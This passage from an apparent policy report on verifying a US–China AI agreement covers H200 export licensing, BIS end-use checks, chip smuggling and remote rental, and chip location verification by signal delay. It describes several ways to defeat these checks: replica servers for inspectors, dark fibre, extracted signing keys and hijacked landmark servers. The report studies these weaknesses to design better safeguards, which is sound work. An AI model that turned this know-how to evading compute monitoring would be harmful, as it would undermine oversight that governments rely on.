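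Some duties continue after delivery. A buyer that rents out computing power may not transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. Read strictly, this would stop a company such as Alibaba, which rents out computing power and publishes open-weight models, from publishing a model it had trained on H200s. It is unclear whether BIS means to apply the condition that way.

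The application includes some of the same information as a declaration under an AI agreement, such as the number of chips and who has them. But companies supply the information, and an American exporter vouches for much of it on its Chinese customer's behalf. Nobody has to report training runs, and the rule does not limit their size. A civilian buyer with 10,000 licensed H200s could carry out the hypothetical banned run of 10^25 operations without breaking any of these conditions.

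The rule sets no penalties of its own. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, wilful violations of export rules carry up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million each. BIS can also impose civil fines or bar a company from exporting. These penalties work best against American exporters, since a buyer in Beijing is largely out of reach. BIS can punish such a buyer mainly by cutting off its supplies, which is a weaker threat if the buyer plans to switch to Chinese chips anyway.

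### American officials at Chinese sites

BIS also checks some buyers in person. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) describes two kinds of end-use check. Before anything ships, a pre-licence check establishes that the buyer is genuine. After the goods arrive, a post-shipment verification checks whether the buyer is following the rules. Specialists search shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for the riskiest deliveries, and tell export control officers, most of whom work abroad, which ones to check.

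The officers need the Chinese government's consent to make visits in China. In April 2004, after years of disagreement over the visits, the two countries' commerce departments exchanged letters on an "end-use visit understanding". Neither government is known to have published the letters. BIS sends its requests to China's Ministry of Commerce, which arranges the visits and can send its own officials along. Only the US carries out inspections under this arrangement, but it is probably the closest thing the two countries have to a working inspection system for advanced technology.

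The ministry could also use its position to stall the checks. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, said it routinely "constrained" them and sometimes gave American officials only half a day, according to Export Compliance Daily (2022).

On 7 October 2022 BIS made delay expensive. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* sets out the new procedure:

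1. If 60 days pass after BIS requests a check and nobody has completed it, BIS puts the company on its Unverified List, which adds paperwork and delay to the company's purchases from the United States.
2. If another 60 days pass because the host government has not cooperated, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. A company on that list generally needs a licence for American goods and often cannot get one.

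Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* notes that the restrictions apply whether the company or its government is responsible for a check not taking place. A factory willing to admit US officials could lose its suppliers because a ministry in Beijing had not arranged the visit. This gave Chinese companies a reason to press their government to cooperate.

BIS added 31 Chinese entities to the Unverified List the same day and removed nine. The additions included the memory chip maker YMTC, which members of Congress already wanted on the Entity List, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022). For companies already listed, the second 60-day period ended on 6 December. That day Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, said, "We are seeing better behavior," according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks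 in China* (2022). BIS removed 25 Chinese entities from the list later in December after completing its checks, and another 27 in August 2023. It moved YMTC to the Entity List instead, but the reason it gave was the risk that YMTC would pass goods to companies such as Huawei, not a missed visit.

Completed checks in China rose sharply, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023). Its *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) reports that BIS carried out more than 130 between the policy change and January 2024. That is roughly 100 a year, four times the average rate of chemical weapons inspections in China. Worldwide, BIS completed more than 1,500 checks in 2023.

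The threat of listing probably explains much of the increase, since Estevez saw a change within two months. But China also lifted its Covid restrictions in December 2022, which made visits much easier in 2023. The totals cover every kind of controlled product and do not show how many checks, if any, took place at data centres.

A data centre would be harder to check than a factory with one controlled machine. Suppose a buyer has 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers. An officer with four hours would have to inspect more than five servers a minute to see them all, so a random sample is more practical. If the buyer has secretly moved 10% of the servers elsewhere, checking 30 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If it has moved only 1%, the officer would have to check more than 250 for the same confidence. Sampling works only if the officer chooses which servers to inspect and the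 buyer cannot fill the gaps with servers borrowed from another site.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined whether BIS had carried out post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong on time and had pursued violators. According to Salehi's *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (2026), the auditors found that BIS was not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up. A staff shortage may be part of the reason. In 2025 BIS asked Congress for money to hire 18 more export control officers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). If the auditors are right, Washington has not fully used the access Beijing already gives it.

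### The terms for H200 sales

The 2026 rule caps the computing power an exporter can sell to China and Macau. For each chip model, the total may be no more than half of what American customers have received since the model went on sale. If American customers had received a million H200s, Chinese customers could receive up to 500,000. The cap keeps China's supply of that model below that of the United States, but it does not account for the other chips China has.

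An independent laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence says. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale. TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States on their way to China, and President Trump used this route to impose a charge. His January proclamation put a 25% duty on such chips when they enter the country, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The charge is legally an import duty, separate from the licensing rule, though press accounts often call it a share of Nvidia's revenue.

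The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a commercial reason for allowing sales of the H200 to China. It quoted its current head, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that selling the chip there "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The extra knowledge about Chinese compute seems to have been a by-product.

Chinese academics objected to the conditions. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that sending the chips through the United States for testing increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. It also argues that Beijing could see accepting the charge and "unilateral testing requirements" as recognising American authority over the supply chain. Chinese engineers could retest the chips on arrival, which might reduce the worry about tampering, though a well-hidden flaw is hard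 to find. Retesting would not resolve the complaint about authority, because China has no part in choosing the laboratory or setting the test.

The Chinese government's actions suggest that it shared some of these doubts, or simply wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. Just before the Beijing summit in May, Washington approved sales of up to 75,000 H200s to each of about ten Chinese companies. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reports that none of the chips had arrived by the time Trump left. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far.

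China then began to let in some H200 chips under its own import licenses, so both governments were now licensing the same chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. He puts each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, though according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), this includes Hopper chips other than the H200. On 17 November the company said it was no longer shipping H200s to China. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips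 To China*, citing Reuters, reports that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all the chips in Hong Kong, they would have cost $4,000 each, a small fraction of the usual price. Nvidia may not have counted most of them as sales yet, or the estimate may be too high. The best guess is that tens of thousands of H200s had reached the mainland by mid-November. Even that would be enough for several runs of 10^25 operations at once.

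BIS may not know the buyers it approves well either. The New York Times visited the addresses of two approved companies and found empty offices, where receptionists did not recognise the companies' names, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. One of the companies, New Matrix, has owners with ties to a private equity firm under American restrictions, and two analysts suspected that it was a front (Cybernews, *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*). The empty offices may have an innocent explanation, but a pre-licence check is supposed to establish that before a sale. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). If so, the weakness in the checks came from Washington and had little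 to do with Chinese obstruction.

### Smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips

BIS learns nothing from licences about chips that companies obtain without them. In March 2026 American prosecutors brought charges over an alleged scheme to smuggle $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China through a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. At $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be 50,000 chips, perhaps more than the licensed H200s on the mainland. Nobody can work out the total number of smuggled chips from only the schemes that investigators discover.

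Chinese companies could also rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. The hardware never entered China, so inspectors carrying out an end-use check would find it at the licensed location.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this route with a rule on remote access to GPUs. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, was therefore also behind one of the year's main restrictions on Chinese AI. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting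 GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the effective date as 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

Under the rule, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence for American chips if it gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters are expected to keep records of how the data centre screens its customers and whether Chinese owners control those customers. If a data centre refuses to supply this information, that counts as a warning sign. In effect, foreign companies have to collect information about Chinese customers for the American government.

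An H200 scores about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips. A Chinese company renting just under that number would need more than a year for a run of 10^25 operations, so the threshold is fairly useful for the imagined cap. But a run of 10^24 operations, the strictest limit in the proposals described earlier, would take only about 38 days. A company might also rent from several data centres that do not share work, although splitting a training run between them would be difficult.

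BIS claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited this kind of rental. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was outside its rules. The change is likely to make Chinese officials more suspicious of how Washington would interpret a treaty.

China's commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and other countries, and threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is China's usual term for applying American law outside the United States. Neither reported statement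 mentions checks on American data centres in return.

The largest gap is in chips that China makes itself. According to Fudan University, Chinese designs accounted for more than 41% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025. No American exporter sells these chips, so no export application records the buyer.

| Chips a Chinese company uses | What American officials can learn from the controls | What they can miss |
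|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | The buyer, the number and the remote customers, as companies report them | Later diversion; what the buyer trains |
| Smuggled chips | Details of the schemes that investigators uncover | The total, and where the chips are |
| Chips rented abroad | Since November 2026, Chinese customers above the threshold, if data centres report honestly | Smaller rentals; hidden ownership |
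| Chinese-made chips | Nothing directly, though sales of chipmaking equipment hint at factory capacity | The number, the owners and the location |

Tracking devices could help to find smuggled chips, but not Chinese-made ones unless China agreed to install them.

### The dispute over distillation

Chip controls also do not stop a Chinese company from distilling an American model, since it can collect the model's answers over the internet. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of doing this on an "industrial scale". It announced no sanctions, but told agencies to share intelligence with American AI companies, help them improve their defences and look for ways to hold the foreign groups accountable.

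The Next Web also describes the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that Representative Bill Huizenga had introduced a week earlier. It would direct the government to identify organisations that use "improper query-and-copy techniques" and put them on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Existing law may not cover these techniques, since a model's answers may not count as trade secrets.

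Most of the public evidence comes from the companies. In February Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI told a congressional committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

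At 2,000 tokens each, sixteen million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the 20 trillion in the earlier example of a large training run. Distillation on this scale could not replace the main training run, but it could teach a model to reason or write code well late in training, when the quality of examples matters more than the quantity. It would therefore weaken a cap on compute somewhat, because a developer could get a more capable model from a training run below the limit.

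Beijing rejected the accusations in April and again in September, when the commerce ministry called them groundless and said distillation was common practice. The September reply is not entirely consistent, since it defends the conduct it denies. The ministry may have meant that Chinese companies use distillation as everyone does, but do not steal.

Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. Chinese officials cannot examine the American companies' account records, which hold the evidence, and the Americans cannot examine the Chinese developers' training data. A neutral examiner could compare the two under a confidentiality agreement. Neither government is known to have proposed this, and Washington has responded with intelligence sharing and possible sanctions, which it can carry out alone.

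### Are controls better than a treaty?

The argument for relying on export controls is that they do not require the United States to believe what China says. Under a compute cap, American officials would have to wait for declarations, negotiate access and persuade others that any violation was real, while American companies kept to the limit. The United States can require export licences without China's agreement or a Senate vote. If BIS distrusts a buyer, it can refuse to license the next shipment. A company that cannot get enough chips cannot carry out a very large training run, whatever it or its government intends. Relying on controls also lets the United States keep Chinese inspectors out of its own data centres, which matters to people who fear espionage more than cheating.

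This is persuasive for chips that China cannot make or get elsewhere. But controls still rely on other people, even if they do not rely on a Chinese promise. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs exporters to screen their buyers, foreign data centres to report their customers and China's commerce ministry to arrange visits. It also needs allies to apply similar controls, and its *FY 2025 Annual Report* acknowledges that theirs do not fully match American ones, particularly on chipmaking equipment. A bill in Congress would push them to do more.

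Critics can object that controls offer China nothing in return. Under a treaty, China would accept limits and inspections, but American companies would face the same ones. Under the controls, China can at best buy some older chips, at a higher price and after answering questions that American buyers are not asked. It therefore has no reason to help the system work beyond avoiding penalties, and some reason to evade the controls. China can also copy the method. It restricts exports of rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need, and its commerce ministry has asked foreign buyers for details of their production and customers.

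The other objection is that controls encourage China to build its own chips. Trump said in May that China had not approved H200 purchases because "they want to develop their own". Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, had warned that it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek adapted its models to Huawei's chips. Each customer that switches to Chinese chips reduces American revenue and removes a source of information.

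It is hard to know how much of this the controls caused. China was spending heavily on its chip industry long before October 2022, and it kept most H200s out even after Washington allowed their export. Relaxing the controls evidently does not reverse the policy, at least within a year. But companies whose supplies were cut off, restored and cut off again have good reason not to depend on those supplies, and Chinese officials can point to that history when they tell companies to buy domestic chips.

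The United States has combined restrictions with agreed inspections before. China opened its audit firms to American inspectors when Chinese companies risked losing access to American stock exchanges, and it allowed more end-use checks when Chinese companies risked losing American suppliers. Washington could try the same with AI, for example by offering more chips to companies that accept regular visits. But Chinese companies depended on American investors and suppliers in those cases, and they will depend less on American chips as Chinese factories produce more.

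## Tracking the location of AI chips

An export licence records where an AI chip is supposed to be, but American officials cannot visit every data centre to check, and buyers can deceive the officials who do visit. Avellar and Grunewald describe the Super Micro smuggling case, in which prosecutors allege that smugglers sent the real servers to China and set out non-working replicas with serial-number stickers for the inspectors. Location verification, which uses technical means to confirm where a chip is, would make this trick harder because a replica cannot produce the real chip's signature.

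Since 2025, members of Congress have tried to require location checks for exported chips, and Chinese regulators have treated the idea as a security threat. The same technique could help verify an AI agreement if it covered both countries' chips.

### How signal delay limits distance

GPS would seem the obvious tool, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* notes that anyone can fake its signals for about $200, and they may not reach the inside of a data centre. Most proposals instead measure how long a chip takes to answer a message:

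1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to that particular chip.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance the chip could be from it.

The last step works because light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If t is the round-trip time in seconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

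D = 200,000 × t / 2

The division by two accounts for the signal traveling both ways. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore shows only that the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Each millisecond the chip spends on its signature adds 100 km to that limit, making the estimate less precise.

Suppose an exporter has a licence to send chips to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and there is a landmark server across the strait in Singapore. The southern tip of Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from the server. A chip that responds to the server within 10 milliseconds cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland.

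With several servers, the chip must be where all the circles overlap. IAPS puts the precision of such methods at 10 to 1,000 km. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports test results accurate to 79 km where many landmarks were nearby and to 298 km where the closest suitable one was farther away.

The method is also cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip, would cost under $1 million, and a server network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald think a working system could be ready in about a year, while Scher and Thiergart estimated two to four years.

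### Why a slow reply proves little

If the chip takes 40 milliseconds to answer the Singapore server, it could be up to 4,000 km away, which is far enough to be in Shanghai. But a chip in Johor could take just as long if the network is congested or the route is indirect. IAPS traced one message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km, though the cities are 7,500 km apart. The owner can also delay the reply deliberately. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a chip that replies slowly may be nearby too.

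A regulator could count every late reply as a failure and send an inspector. That would stop owners from using delays as an excuse, but it would also flag honest owners whose replies were late. To allow for radio and satellite links, which can be faster than fibre, a cautious regulator might calculate distances using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second. The 10-millisecond reply would then show only that the chip was within 1,500 km, instead of 1,000. IAPS experimented with real network times and found that under this stricter rule, chips close to a server might fail to prove they were nearby more than half the time.

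Some systems try to be more precise by assuming that messages travel at normal internet speeds. A smuggler can defeat these systems with dark fibre, a private cable that avoids the usual detours and congestion and so makes a distant chip seem closer. IAPS estimates that leasing a line for the roughly 100 km between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdańsk in Poland would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Anyone with thousands of AI chips could afford that. Dark fibre does not defeat the simple formula above, because light travels no faster in a private cable than in any other fibre.

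Stealing the key is a more serious attack. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. A smuggler could then load the key onto an ordinary computer in Johor, whose quick responses would make a chip in Shanghai appear to be there. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by hardware fingerprints instead. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests. An attacker could also take over the landmark servers and falsify their clocks. IAPS cites research in which controlling a third of the servers shifted the estimated location by about 700 km.

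### What a chip's location does not reveal

A signed reply shows roughly where a chip is, but not what it is computing or who is using it. If a Chinese company rents chips in Johor over the internet, the chips' location does not change. The method also cannot track a chip during shipping and storage, because it works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network. A chip that stops replying may have been smuggled, broken down or been switched off.

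Under the imagined ban on training runs above 10^25 operations, a developer could carry out a forbidden run on 10,000 declared chips while every chip correctly reported its location. Location checks would still help inspectors compare a declaration with the chips in place and notice if thousands of chips stopped reporting at once, but they would not reveal unregistered chips.

### American proposals

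The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the government "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips to keep them out of "countries of concern", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The plan also called for the Commerce Department to work with intelligence officials on enforcement, and for more end-use checks in countries where diversion was likely, but none of these recommendations required companies to do anything.

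The Chip Security Act would. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored a House version. The most detailed recent text is the one that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI data-centre chips. The permitted mechanisms include:

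- delay-based checks using a trusted landmark server;
- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- regular statements from an American-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for.

Under this text of the Act, Commerce could rely on audits and company statements for some buyers, although news reports often say the Act requires location trackers. Commerce could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and require a report whenever a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted. It would have to explain how the rules would work in countries with data localisation laws, presumably including China.

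The text also says that it does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or physical changes to chips for location checks. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. This is too strong, because not requiring kill switches is different from banning them. The same list excludes chips inside the United States, so the Act would be unilateral monitoring as defined here.

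The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. The Lobby's *Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. The House passed its version of that bill on 22 July by 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but it is unclear whether it included Huizenga's amendment. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version includes the Act, and that the White House had discussed the chip bills with lawmakers without endorsing them.

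Momentum for the chip bills grew in November after reports about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that is an Nvidia customer. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States over alleged chip smuggling, and says it complies with export law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the bills on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of an AI safety campaign group, who put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. The Act was not yet law at that point.

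The Commerce Department has no known general rule requiring location verification for AI chips. It already requires foreign data centres in one of its trusted-buyer programmes to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, as Avellar and Grunewald note. Its November 2026 rule on remote access added customer-screening duties. Both sets of requirements rely mainly on companies' records rather than signals from the chips.

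### Nvidia's objections and its own software

Nvidia long denied that chip smuggling was a problem, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 1 December 2026 he conceded to a congressional committee that some chips had reached China, according to a congressman quoted in The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Huang maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

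The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also argued in March 2026 that the technology was not ready, calling the Act's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). He admits that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

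Nvidia has built part of such a system. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips and can report which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the software, so that the companies could verify their chips' location for Commerce Department audits (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*).

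The software covers just over 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips by Epoch AI's count. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as saying that the software sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself. Smugglers would presumably not run it, so it will be most useful for confirming that honest customers still have their chips, which lets investigators concentrate on everyone else.

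The security objection is harder to dismiss. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the Act to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device designed to let the US government read private messages. Clipper failed partly because it deliberately weakened security. The comparison is weak for a signed reply, because advanced chips can already prove their identity and the reply gives no one access to a customer's data. It is much stronger for remote shutdown, because a hacker who gained access to the shutdown mechanism could disable whole data centres.

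### The H20 backdoor dispute

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to sell in China under earlier export limits. Washington stopped those sales in April 2025 and said in mid-July that it would allow them again. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 and submit supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden way to bypass a device's normal security.

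In its notice, the regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, although Congress had not passed the bill proposing them. It also said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown as mature. It published no technical evidence about the H20, which was already on sale.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote a longer defence under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." He also argued against American proposals to build such controls into chips.

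A chip can confirm its location without letting anyone control it or switch it off, although the Chinese regulator grouped these functions together. Some Americans have also proposed combining them. IAPS discusses "region locking", which would disable or slow down a chip whose location nobody could verify. Foster plans to propose next year that advanced chips check for a valid operating licence before connecting. If the United States issued the licences, it could shut down a Chinese data centre by refusing to renew them. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers. China therefore has some reason to worry about future chips, although none of this shows that the H20 had a backdoor.

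Beijing also had a commercial reason to warn about Nvidia's H20 chip, since it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. In August 2025, the state newspaper People's Daily called on Nvidia to provide convincing proof of security, and the state media account Yuyuantantian told readers they could choose not to buy the H20. The Cyberspace Administration is not known to have published a finding on whether the chip had a backdoor.

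Later official Chinese statements have addressed American policy in general more than how tracking works. The Korea Times reported that by November 2026 Beijing had repeatedly denounced the Chip Security Act and two related bills as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun dismissed the espionage allegations surrounding Nvidia as a smear.

### What a reciprocal version would need

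Export officials want to know that a chip is not in China, but inspectors under an AI agreement would need to know that declared chips in both China and the United States are where each government says they are. A server in Singapore would be too far away to confirm this. To place a chip within 50 km, a server would need the chip's reply within half a millisecond, so the server would have to be close to the data centre and probably in the same country.

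The two governments would therefore have to agree on who runs the servers. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip manufacturers run them, which for most exported chips means Nvidia, but China would be unlikely to trust an American company to check American compliance. IAPS warns that Chinese security agencies could get access to servers in China. American agencies could likewise get access to servers in the United States. The best arrangement may be for each government to seal and operate its own server near the other's declared sites. Beijing would have to consent to any such server in China under its doctrine of cyber-sovereignty.

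Some sites, such as military data centres, might be too secret even for this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure processor that could measure its own distance from a landmark without identifying itself. It could then prove that it was in a permitted area, and nobody could use the proof to match a chip to a particular site. Both governments would have to trust the processor.

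An agreement would have to cover chips in the United States too, so Congress would have to go beyond a bill that leaves out domestic chips. Most of the checks would be on American companies, because the United States has far more AI chips than China. China would also have reason to distrust the results, because Nvidia puts the secret keys in its chips and the US government might order it to make copies. A small computer with copied keys could then answer location checks from a declared data centre in Virginia while the real chips trained a forbidden model elsewhere.

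The United States would have the same worry about Huawei's keys. Inspectors from both countries could reduce this dependence on manufacturers by jointly recording each chip's hardware fingerprint when it is installed.

The agreement would also have to cover Chinese-made chips. The US government cannot require Huawei to add a signing key or update its firmware, so the Chinese government would have to impose that requirement.

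Both sides would also want to audit the firmware to check that it answers location requests accurately and contains no kill switch. Manufacturers guard this code, so the audit might take place at a neutral laboratory, with each chip later proving that it runs the approved version. Every security update would need a new audit, and the chips would have to block owners from reinstalling older versions with known flaws. Scher and Thiergart note that the H100 seems to have some protection against this, but probably not enough, so a secure system might have to wait for new chips.

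Governments could avoid some of these problems with a physical check. Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking serial numbers at random and giving the chips' owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to an American embassy or consulate. In a reciprocal version, American companies would deliver chips to Chinese diplomats. These checks would not require landmark servers or new firmware, though officials would still have to guard against fake chips and copied serial numbers. The US government would probably object to leaving its newest chips in a Chinese embassy, even overnight, unless American officials could stay with them.

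Neither government is known to have proposed reciprocal chip tracking. The American plans cover only exported chips, and in its known official statements, China objects to those plans without offering an alternative. The nearest thing to a proposal is an unofficial discussion by Shih and colleagues of how the two countries could carry out research on verification that both would trust.

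## US officials on whether an agreement with China could be verified

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said on Fox News in September 2026: "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify." His wording reverses "trust, but verify", the proverb that Ronald Reagan liked to quote to Mikhail Gorbachev. According to the Associated Press, Sacks contrasted the situation with the Cold War and said it would be impossible to confirm that China was honouring a commitment on AI. He warned against being foolish and handing "the whole ball game to China".

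Sacks had stepped down as the president's AI and cryptocurrency czar in May, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, but still co-chaired Trump's council of science and technology advisers. The council does not negotiate with foreign governments, so his television interview is weaker evidence of policy than a White House text, although Trump has been just as hostile to a slowdown.

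### The proposals Sacks was answering

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to the newsletter writer amodo in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, they asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. The tools amodo discusses include network taps, power monitors, audits and intelligence. The think tank IFP also wants Washington to prepare verification measures with China, and proposes at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the government's testing office.

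Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in an essay on 12 September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," according to NDTV's *"Pause AI": US Senator To Trump, Xi* (2026). He proposed action inside each company, then among companies and governments, and finally worldwide. Anthropic promised to start by giving outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Only the worldwide step requires China's participation, and Amodei told CBS that a joint "speed limit on the rate of AI progress" would probably be very difficult to achieve.

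David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI on X to "go ahead" and slow down on their own, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He suspected that they wanted regulation to protect their market position, and said China was "very unlikely to join a global agreement".

Senator Bernie Sanders called for a treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and compared it to Reagan's nuclear agreement with Gorbachev, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*. Sacks's Fox interview seems to have been mainly about this proposal. *My interview with @IngrahamAngle last night*, a Free Republic forum post by SmokingJoe (2026), reproduced Sacks's 17 September message about the interview and listed the on-screen captions, including "Bernie begs Trump for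 an AI treaty with China". If the interview was mainly about Sanders's proposal, Sacks was responding to the idea of a full pause, under which the United States would lose most by wrongly trusting China.

### What other officials have said

No Biden official is known to have said publicly whether a limit on AI could be verified. Jake Sullivan defended the 2024 nuclear pledge as a place to start, but did not claim that it could be verified.

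Vice President JD Vance came closer to addressing verification in a May 2025 newspaper interview, when he was asked whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development. He said he did not know, because of the "arms race component", and asked whether China would pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 technical paper discussed below, quotes his answer.

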